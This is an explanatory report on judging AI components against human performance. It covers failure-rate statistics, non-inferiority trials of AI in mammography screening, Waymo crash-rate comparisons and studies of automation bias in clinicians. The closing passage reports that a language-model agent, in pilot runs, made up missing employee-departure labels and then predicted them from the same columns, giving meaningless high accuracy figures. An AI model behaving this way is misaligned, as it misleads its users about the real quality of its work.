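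The most recent comparison, *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026), tested 14 models on photographs of everyday objects at eight levels of blur. In seven of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, blur reduced accuracy about as much as it did in people. No model tolerated more blur than people did. The models and the people did not always fail on the same photographs, but neither did any two people. The human data are limited because they come from four observers who saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds. They belong to the same collection that Xu, Dickens and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent.

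Chen's result also does not show whether these models would meet the requirements of Hu and colleagues. Chen summed the loss of accuracy over all eight levels of blur and counted a model as equal to people if its total was between 80% and 125% of theirs. A model could reach that total by making mistakes under light blur, which people see through easily, and doing better than people under heavy blur. It would still fail the 2022 rule, which forbids those mistakes under light blur.

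## Showing that the AI meets the standard

A requirement such as "miss at most one stationary car in 1,000" is useful only if testers can check whether the component meets it. They usually run the component on a sample of cases and count its failures. How much they can conclude from the count depends on how many cases they ran, where the cases came from and how low the permitted failure rate is.

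### What a clean run shows

If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any p that would have made such a clean run unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would take about 4,700 trials.

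Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards the sample size, n. If 3,000 women attend screening and eight in every 1,000 have cancer, the test includes only 24 cancers. If the software flags all 24, the test shows only that it misses fewer than about 12% of cancers. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 video frames of one parked car are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

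Even a long record without a fatal crash can prove little about safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. By the rule of three, their true rate could still have been as high as 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. That is nearly three times the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who were involved in 0.022 per million miles.

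The 95% also depends on assumptions that the formula does not test, such as whether the software stayed the same throughout the test. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing each doubt about these assumptions into the safety argument as a "defeater", a reason the claim might not hold, and answering it separately. A software update is an obvious defeater. Strictly, it resets the count to zero unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the failure in question.

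### One failure in a billion hours

The conventional limit for catastrophic failures in a large aeroplane is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take three billion test hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand test rigs running day and night.

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing alone cannot support such a claim. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long the tests would take. It also argued that a designer cannot avoid the problem by installing two separately written programs, each of which fails about once in 30,000 hours, and multiplying the two probabilities to get one in a billion. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible test could establish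 that to the accuracy required. The same objection applies to multiplying an AI's miss rate by a radiologist's.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system has run for some period without failing, an observer with no strong prior opinion should give it only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. They also examined other evidence, including good development practice and the record of similar products, and found it too weak to close the gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

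Engineers usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it, because they know how they built it and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results, but somebody who wants the system approved may choose a convenient starting belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out conservative Bayesian methods that limit this risk. The engineers state only what they can defend, and the analyst makes the least favourable assumptions about the rest.

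For example, a component might be required to fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. Its engineers are 90% sure that it fails no more than once in 10,000, and they have no view about the remaining 10%. The least favourable assumption is that a good component fails exactly once in 10,000 uses and a bad one only slightly more than once in 1,000, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The odds that the component is good start at 9 to 1 and rise slightly with each trial without a failure. After about 830 such trials they reach 19 to 1, or 95%, compared with the 3,000 trials needed under the rule of three.

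At the other end of the scale, the method saves the same proportion of the testing, but the remaining testing is still impractical. If the target is one failure in a billion hours and the engineers are already 90% sure that the rate is one in ten billion, the same calculation requires about 830 million hours, or about 95 years on a thousand test rigs. After a million hours without a failure, or 114 years on a single rig, their confidence would have risen from 90% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nearly all of their confidence would still come from what they believed before testing, which is the problem Littlewood and Strigini identified.

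In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that earlier work on combining prior knowledge with road tests did not explain where that knowledge would come from. They try to obtain it by testing the component itself. For most developers, the practical solution is to design the system so that no AI component needs a one-in-a-billion failure rate. In the earlier example of a crash budget, the detector was allowed to make its dangerous pattern of errors in at most one in 100,000 approaches. Showing that it meets this limit takes 300,000 approaches without that pattern, which a large fleet could manage.

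### Testing on the cases that occur in use

A failure rate describes a component in a particular mix of circumstances. Engineers call that mix the operational profile. Consider a camera system that spots other aircraft and makes an error in 5% of hazy scenes and 0.1% of clear ones:

| | Share of scenes that are hazy | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 2.55% |
| Inland airfield | 2% | about 0.2% |
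| Coastal airfield | 20% | about 1.1% |

The test gives the wrong error rate for both airfields, although every error in it is real. To estimate the error rate at an airfield, the tester has to weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs there.

A random sample of scenes from normal operation would have the right weights but very few of the rare scenes. At the inland airfield, 3,000 randomly chosen scenes would include about 60 with haze. The tester can instead collect extra hazy scenes, measure each kind separately and apply the weights afterwards. This also gives a separate figure for haze, which may be more useful than the average to a pilot who often flies in it.

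Dong and colleagues take this idea much further by dividing all possible inputs to an image classifier into small regions. For each region, they estimate how likely it is to come up in use and what proportion of slightly altered inputs the classifier gets wrong. They multiply the two and add up the results to estimate the probability that the classifier will be wrong on a random input. The estimate is only as good as the operational profile, which nobody knows exactly before a system enters service.

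They also distinguish between testing to find failures and testing to estimate a failure rate, which developers can easily confuse. Searching for as many failures as possible helps a developer fix the component, but it cannot give the failure rate, because the tester chose the cases for being difficult. A thousand failures found this way do not show that the component is unsafe, and a long search that finds none does not establish its failure rate either.

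### Testing whether an AI is no worse than people

When the standard is human performance, the experts' performance and the AI's are both uncertain. A common mistake is to conclude that the AI is as good as the experts because a small trial found no statistically significant difference. Suppose readers find 85 of 100 cancers in one group of women, and an AI finds 78 of 100 in another. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 18 percentage points worse than the readers to 4 points better, so the trial was too small to show whether the AI is as good.

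A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the AI. Before the test, the researchers set a margin, the largest shortfall they will accept, and assume that the AI falls short by at least that much. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall is below the margin.

The size of the trial follows from four choices. In this example, sensitivity is 85% in both groups and the margin is 5 points. The researchers accept a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is exactly 5 points worse, and they want a 90% chance of passing one that is as good as the readers. The last two choices correspond to 1.96 and 1.28 standard errors:

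cancers per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,070

At eight cancers per 1,000 women, each group needs about 134,000 women, so the whole trial needs 268,000. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple these numbers.

Researchers need far fewer women if the AI and the readers examine the same images. Differences between the two groups of women then disappear, and only the cancers that one side finds and the other misses add uncertainty. If the AI and the readers disagree on 10% of cancers, the study needs (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.05², or about 420 cancers, which means about 52,500 women instead of 268,000. Researchers who have stored images with known outcomes can also select the cancers directly.

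Each woman receives only one course of care, so a comparison on the same images cannot show how staff would have acted on the AI's answer or whether the woman would have been better off. Answering those questions requires a trial in which different women receive different kinds of screening.

The margin matters as much as the sample size. Among 80 women with cancer, a shortfall of 5 points means four more missed cancers. An AI can also pass a non-inferiority test when the trial shows that it is worse than people. If the AI detected 82% of cancers and people detected 85%, with 5,000 cancers in each group, the confidence interval would run from 4.5 points worse to 1.5 points worse. The AI would pass because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin.

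Small losses can also add up if each new product only has to match the one before it. Three replacements in a row, each 4 points less sensitive than the last, would lower a service's sensitivity from 85% to 73% without any of them exceeding the margin. Comparing every new product with the original human figure would prevent this.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening so far. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either normal double reading or AI-supported screening.

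In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome because these include the cancers that screening missed. They set the margin at 20%, so the AI group's rate could be at most 1.2 times the control group's.

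| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.2, so the AI arrangement passed. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 18% but did not establish a reduction. Lund University's headline is "Fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

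The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, and each extra one raises measured sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Even with 93 interval cancers in each group, sensitivity would have been about 78% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group.

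More than half of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections. How much the women with these extra cancers benefited depends on whether the cancers would have become dangerous. Lund University describes most of them as small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding early. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers present these figures as descriptive only.

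People still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it did not test software that reports normal mammograms without a human reader. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, first author Jessie Gommers said the study does not support replacing health professionals, because the method still requires at least one radiologist. The trial is good evidence for using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader in a service like Sweden's.

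### What PRAIM adds

The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger, with 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI. The recall rate was slightly lower. These results come from routine work, so they may reflect ordinary practice better than a trial does.

But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women were not assigned at random. The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software. If radiologists used it more often for images that looked difficult, that group would have contained more cancers from the start. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and for the software's assessment, but they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for using the AI, such as a lump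 that the woman had mentioned.

The study also did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it could not show whether the extra detections led to fewer cancers later. Some of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the software. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in both PRAIM and MASAI, and because MASAI was randomised, its result makes it less likely that selection explains all of the increase in PRAIM. But the two studies used different software in different ways, so neither confirms the size of the other's effect.

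### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

A randomised trial of driverless cars would be hard to arrange, so researchers compare crash rates instead. The largest comparison comes from the operator itself. The figures that Waymo (2026) released in September cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June:

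| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

There were only about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common than expected, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common.

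To make the comparison fairer, Waymo takes the human figures from the same counties, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also increases the human injury figure, because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this increase, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbags.

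The adjustments do not account for crash rates generally being higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages. They also omit vehicle age, and the company's taxis are newer than most cars. To address this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used recent models as a second benchmark in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the recent models.

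### An outside check

Teoh and colleagues provide a check from outside Waymo, in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. During the years they studied, Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report minor damage such as a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any cases left unresolved.

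This filter has a large effect. Waymo's cars had 372 crashes in driverless operation from 2021 to 2024, or about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06 for crashes reported to the police. The researchers kept only the 64 that a person would or might have reported, which gave a rate of 1.28, 68% lower than the human one.

Such judgements are subjective, but modest errors would not reverse the result. Waymo's rate would match the human rate at about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, 139 of the 308 crashes that the researchers excluded would have to be reportable. The researchers also included every doubtful case, which raised Waymo's rate.

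In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on only two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to show whether its cars were better or worse than human drivers there.

The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read such descriptions from all operators and compared them with the data fields in the same reports. The description did not mention the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, or the airbag deployment in at least 20 of 112 crashes with a recorded deployment. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting any crash with a recorded deployment as reportable.

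### Objections to the crash figures

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk. Among the driverless crashes that Jang classed as more serious, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied taxi and 14% of those with an empty one. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Leaving out the empty taxis removes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Part of the effect of empty taxis is a real benefit, because there are fewer people to hurt, but it does not show better driving. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opens have fallen by about as much as injuries.

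*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that the federal reports alone cannot support claims about comparative safety. The regulator collects them to monitor incidents, the early versions may be incomplete, and crash counts mean little without mileage. This is a serious problem for the other American operators, which publish little or no mileage. It is less serious for the two Waymo studies, because both include mileage and remove duplicate or out-of-scope reports.

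Jang compares the proportions of different kinds of crash, which does not require mileage data. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This suggests that driverless cars are good at not hitting the vehicle in front, but proportions cannot show whether they crash more or less often overall.

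The comparisons also combine many software releases. A new fault in one rare situation, such as the school bus fault, hardly changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small to show a significant difference. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so even two for Waymo would not have been clear evidence of an improvement.

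IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The evidence supports his conclusion for injuries on city streets in the places studied, when the standard is the average driver. It does not cover other companies' cars or driving in snow.

### When the answer is open-ended

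A crash or a cancer can eventually show whose judgement was right, but many language model outputs can't be checked this way, because several answers may be acceptable and experts differ over which is best. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this situation. It is designed for researchers who want a model to label or rate material in place of people, and it tests whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of that group does.

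Imagine that three nurses, Ann, Ben and Cara, sort 100 messages from patients into "today", "this week" and "routine", and a model does the same.

1. Leave out Ann. For each message, check how well her answer matches Ben's and Cara's, and how well the model's does.
2. Give a point to whichever is closer, and a point to both if they tie. If Ben and Cara chose "today", Ann chose "this week" and the model chose "today", only the model gets a point.
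3. Work out the percentage of messages on which each scored a point.
4. Test statistically whether the model's percentage is less than a chosen margin below Ann's. The paper recommends 20 points when the people are experts.
5. Repeat the steps with Ben left out and then Cara, using a stricter threshold for significance because there are three tests.
6. Pass the model if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

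The results might look like this:

| Nurse left out | Model closer | Nurse closer | Ties | Model's score | Nurse's score | Gap | Clearly under 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 18 | 70 | 82% | 88% | 6 | Yes |
| Ben | 15 | 17 | 68 | 83% | 85% | 2 | Yes |
| Cara | 8 | 24 | 68 | 76% | 92% | 16 | No |

With 100 messages, a true gap of 20 points could easily appear as 16 by chance, so the model fails against Cara. It succeeds against the other two nurses and therefore passes, even though all three scored higher than it did.

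The margin is deliberately generous and represents what people are willing to give up for a cheaper and faster answer. The paper recommends a wider margin for experts (20 points) than for crowd workers (10 points) because experts cost more. That reasoning makes sense for labelling research data, but in safety-critical work, expensive experts often do the jobs in which mistakes cause the most harm, so a service would have reason to choose a narrower margin.

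As with any score against experts, agreement doesn't prove that the answers are correct. The procedure also gives every disagreement the same weight, so labelling a heart attack "routine" counts against the model no more than labelling a repeat prescription "today".

For free text, the tester also has to choose a way to measure how similar two answers are. A measure based on general meaning may rate "take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" as nearly identical. A hospital that used the test on medication advice would need a separate check of every drug and dose.

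## How people downstream respond when the AI disagrees or errs

Scoring an AI on stored cases shows how often its answers are right, but not what people will do with them. A radiologist may dismiss a correct warning or accept a wrong one. The Danish estimates for breast screening required assuming that arbitrators would judge the software's flags as accurately as they judge a colleague's. Warren and colleagues used real arbitrators instead of making that assumption.

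### Arbitrating between a radiologist and an AI

The researchers took the records of 50,000 women, 25,000 from each of two London screening centres, and kept the 45,602 that were complete and had images the software could read. Each woman's case went through two versions of screening. The human arm used the opinions of the two people who had originally read her mammogram. In the AI arm, Google's software replaced the second reader. Whenever the centre's rules called for arbitration, two of the 22 participating readers examined the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. The readers made 8,732 of these decisions, none of which affected anyone's care.

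The pairs first looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the software's output, which marked suspicious areas with boxes but without a score. Each reader had watched a ten-minute video about the software and worked through 100 practice cases that showed its answer and the correct one. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

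The first centre arbitrates only when the two readers disagree. The second arbitrates every case in which either reader recommends a recall, even when both do.

| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | Disagreements only | Any recall |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 (3.9% of women) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
| Arbitrations with one reader and the AI | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
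| Increase | 142% | 22% |

The software performed similarly at both centres, but the human readers' results differed. At least one of the two readers flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer at the second centre, where a panel checks every recall, and 6.4% at the first. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference to the arbitration rules. The second centre was already arbitrating so many cases that the software's extra flags had less effect.

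Replacing the second reader with AI cut initial readings by 46%, after allowing for images the software cannot handle. Arbitration adds back some of the time saved. Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, and report that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying the same assumption to their published counts gives a reduction of only about a third at each centre, so a service planning its staffing should recalculate using its own timings.

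### Most of the AI's extra cancers did not survive arbitration

The researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they could count cancers that nobody had found at the original screening. The table shows how many cancers each arm flagged, calculated from the published percentages. Before arbitration, a cancer counts as flagged if either reader recommended a recall.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
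|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screening (interval cancers) | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All | 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

The AI arm began with 23 more interval cancers than the human arm and finished with four more. Counting all cancers, it began with 70 more and finished with nine more.

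Final sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI arm (95% confidence interval from 0.7 lower to 3.2 higher). Specificity was 96.8%, compared with 96.5% with two human readers. Both results met the non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. On this evidence, a service could replace the second reader and save a lot of work without a measurable loss of accuracy. It could not expect to find cancers earlier, although that had seemed likely from the software's results before arbitration.

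### Whether the arbitrators were wrong to overrule

The pairs overruled the AI's correct recalls of 93 women. The original screening had found cancer in 13 of them, 28 had interval cancers, and the next screening found cancer in the other 52.

The same pairs' scepticism towards the AI was sensible as a general policy. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 occasions when it had flagged a woman without cancer, and 96% of their 2,400 decisions to overrule it were right. Accepting those 2,400 recalls would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each additional cancer, compared with about four for each cancer among the recalls the pairs approved in the AI arm.

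Individual decisions are harder to judge. Experts who knew about the cancers had marked their positions for 84 of the 93 women, which made it possible to check the software's boxes:

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

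In the last group, the software correctly flagged the women but boxed tissue that did not contain the cancer, so it is hard to fault the arbitrators for dismissing the marks. The arbitrators are most likely to have made a real mistake with the 24 women who had a single accurate mark. Even in those cases, the experts who marked the cancers had the advantage of hindsight.

Earlier mammograms probably explain some of the decisions. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with 51% of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. A suspicious area that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying, and the readers knew the software did not make that comparison. Misplaced boxes may have contributed too. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27, compared with 0.52 for cancer cases in general.

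In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the software. Twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images were available, and twelve said it flagged calcifications (specks of calcium, which are often harmless) too readily.

Warren and colleagues suggest giving the software access to earlier mammograms, reducing the stray boxes, displaying a confidence value for each box and telling readers how their past cases turned out. Another option is to send cases straight to recall when the software is most confident about them. They tested none of these. Simply persuading readers to trust the software more would be risky, because most of its recalls that reached arbitration were false alarms.

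### Accepting wrong advice

People can also be too ready to accept what a machine tells them, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

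These figures are alarming, but the set-up was unusually likely to mislead. The AI was fictional, and its advice was always right at first, then wrong on 30% of cases. The study also compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) included that baseline in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states and gave each of them nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and each condition is treated differently. The clinicians worked on three cases alone and then on six with an AI that scored how likely each condition was.

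The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the second group, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The results below cover only the predictions withheld from the second group, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
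|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw the wrong predictions, and they made more errors of both kinds. Tiredness may account for part of the fall, because everybody did the unaided cases first. Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, and by 10 points among doctors.

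Wrong advice from a person may do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors did significantly worse with inaccurate advice, whichever label it had. Replacing a colleague with an AI therefore does not necessarily create a new weakness, but a service that does so needs to know how their errors differ.

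### What reduced the effect and what did not

Withholding the doubtful predictions only partly helped Jabbour's clinicians. They stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they still left out needed ones more often than they did without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. In acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment can be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one. The experiment also gave the method an advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

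Experience offers some protection against AI errors. In the mammogram experiment, it reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. When Jabbour and colleagues withheld the wrong predictions, clinicians who had used decision-support software before regained all 9 points they had lost, while newcomers regained 3 of their 12. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be doctors, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

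Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch AI errors. In an earlier randomised study by Jabbour's group, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not solve the problem. The same paper cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained significant errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Warren and colleagues recommend better explanations, but this calls for caution because an explanation can help people check an answer and can also make a wrong one more persuasive.

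Making the advice less direct did not help either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly by adjusting the patient's fluids and the drugs that raise blood pressure. On the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the doctors' treatment decisions, but they were significantly less good in some kinds of complex case. The researchers therefore used six complex cases, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment in advance.

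Each physician received one of three kinds of advice and worked on one randomly chosen case without any:

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers expected the less direct formats to leave more room for independent judgement, but physicians who received a single recommendation did significantly better than those who received a list of treatments to avoid. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians working alone, so we cannot conclude from the 56.3% that the advice helped. The results do show that physicians can receive mostly poor recommendations without doing worse.

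Physicians who saw the AI's recommendations showed some automation bias. They chose the AI's exact treatment in 26.8% of cases, whereas unaided physicians chose the same treatment in 8.0%, and there was no clear sign that they followed good recommendations more readily than bad ones. Many instead chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same drug dose with a different amount of fluid, and this seems to have protected them from bad recommendations. When the recommendation was poor, these similar treatments were optimal far more often than less similar ones. A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

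Several physicians found the lists' conflicting options confusing, and a warning against a good treatment cut the share who chose it from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The form of the decision may explain why the wrong advice did less damage here than in Jabbour's experiment. A physician who partly agrees with a sepsis recommendation can adjust it, but an arbitrator who partly agrees with a recall still has to choose between sending the woman to the clinic and sending her home.

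A service could also make people record their own answer before they see the AI's, as the German screening software did with its alerts. Looking at the case first is not enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's study read each case before they saw the predictions but did not have to commit to an answer, and the wrong predictions still misled them.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

Some apparent automation bias has another cause. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error. The pathologist had changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one in only 12 of the 93, and had also been wrong without the AI in the other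 81.

The assistance did much more good than harm in this trial, correcting 477 readings and making 32 correct ones wrong. It was least useful on the samples the pathologists found hardest. Without the AI, they got about 17% of all readings wrong, but at least 68% of those that the AI got wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because several of those readings may have been of the same difficult sample, but the pathologists still tended to misread the same samples as the AI.

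Overlap of this kind weakens double reading. Two readers who each miss 15% of cancers both miss only 2.25% if their misses are independent. Correlation between the misses adds a second term to the formula, where r runs from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones:

chance that both miss = 0.15² + r × 0.15 × 0.85

With a correlation of 0.3, both readers miss about 6.1% of cancers, nearly three times the figure for independent readers. The second reader misses about 40% of the cancers that the first missed, instead of the usual 15%. Among 80 women with cancer, both readers would miss about five instead of two. Arbitration cannot catch these cases, because the readers agree that nothing is wrong.

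Results from breast screening suggest that Google's software misses many of the cancers that human readers miss. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the software marked at least one suspicious area for 94% of the women whose cancers the original screening had found, but for only about 28% of those whose cancers came to light later. Some of these misses were unavoidable because some of the later cancers were not yet visible.

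To measure how correlated the AI's errors are with those of its staff, a service has to count the cancers that both missed. It also has to keep the two readings separate in daily use. If a radiologist sees the AI's "normal" result before deciding, automation bias can create a correlation that did not show up in testing.

### One model in many places

Two experts rarely miss exactly the same cases, because they trained in different places and have different habits, but copies of one model have the same habits everywhere. Suppose an unusual form of cancer turns up once a year at each of 100 hospitals. If each hospital has its own expert with a 20% chance of missing it, the experts will miss about 20 cases a year, and nearly always between 12 and 28. If all the hospitals instead install the same software, and there is a 20% chance that it can't recognise this cancer, the expected number of misses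 is still 20, but the actual number will be close to either zero or 100.

A fault in a model that every hospital uses would also be harder to notice. When experts make different mistakes, a colleague often disagrees, or one hospital's results look worse than another's. If every hospital's software has the same fault, their results all look alike, and a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer. However, one correction can repair every copy of the model if somebody discovers the fault.

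*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. Twenty professionals each used the same language-model agent to build a tool that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. In pilot runs, the agent made up that information from other columns and then predicted it from the same columns, so its high accuracy figures were meaningless. The instructions warned participants that the information was missing, but 11 of the 15 who got as far as training a model still submitted work with this flaw.

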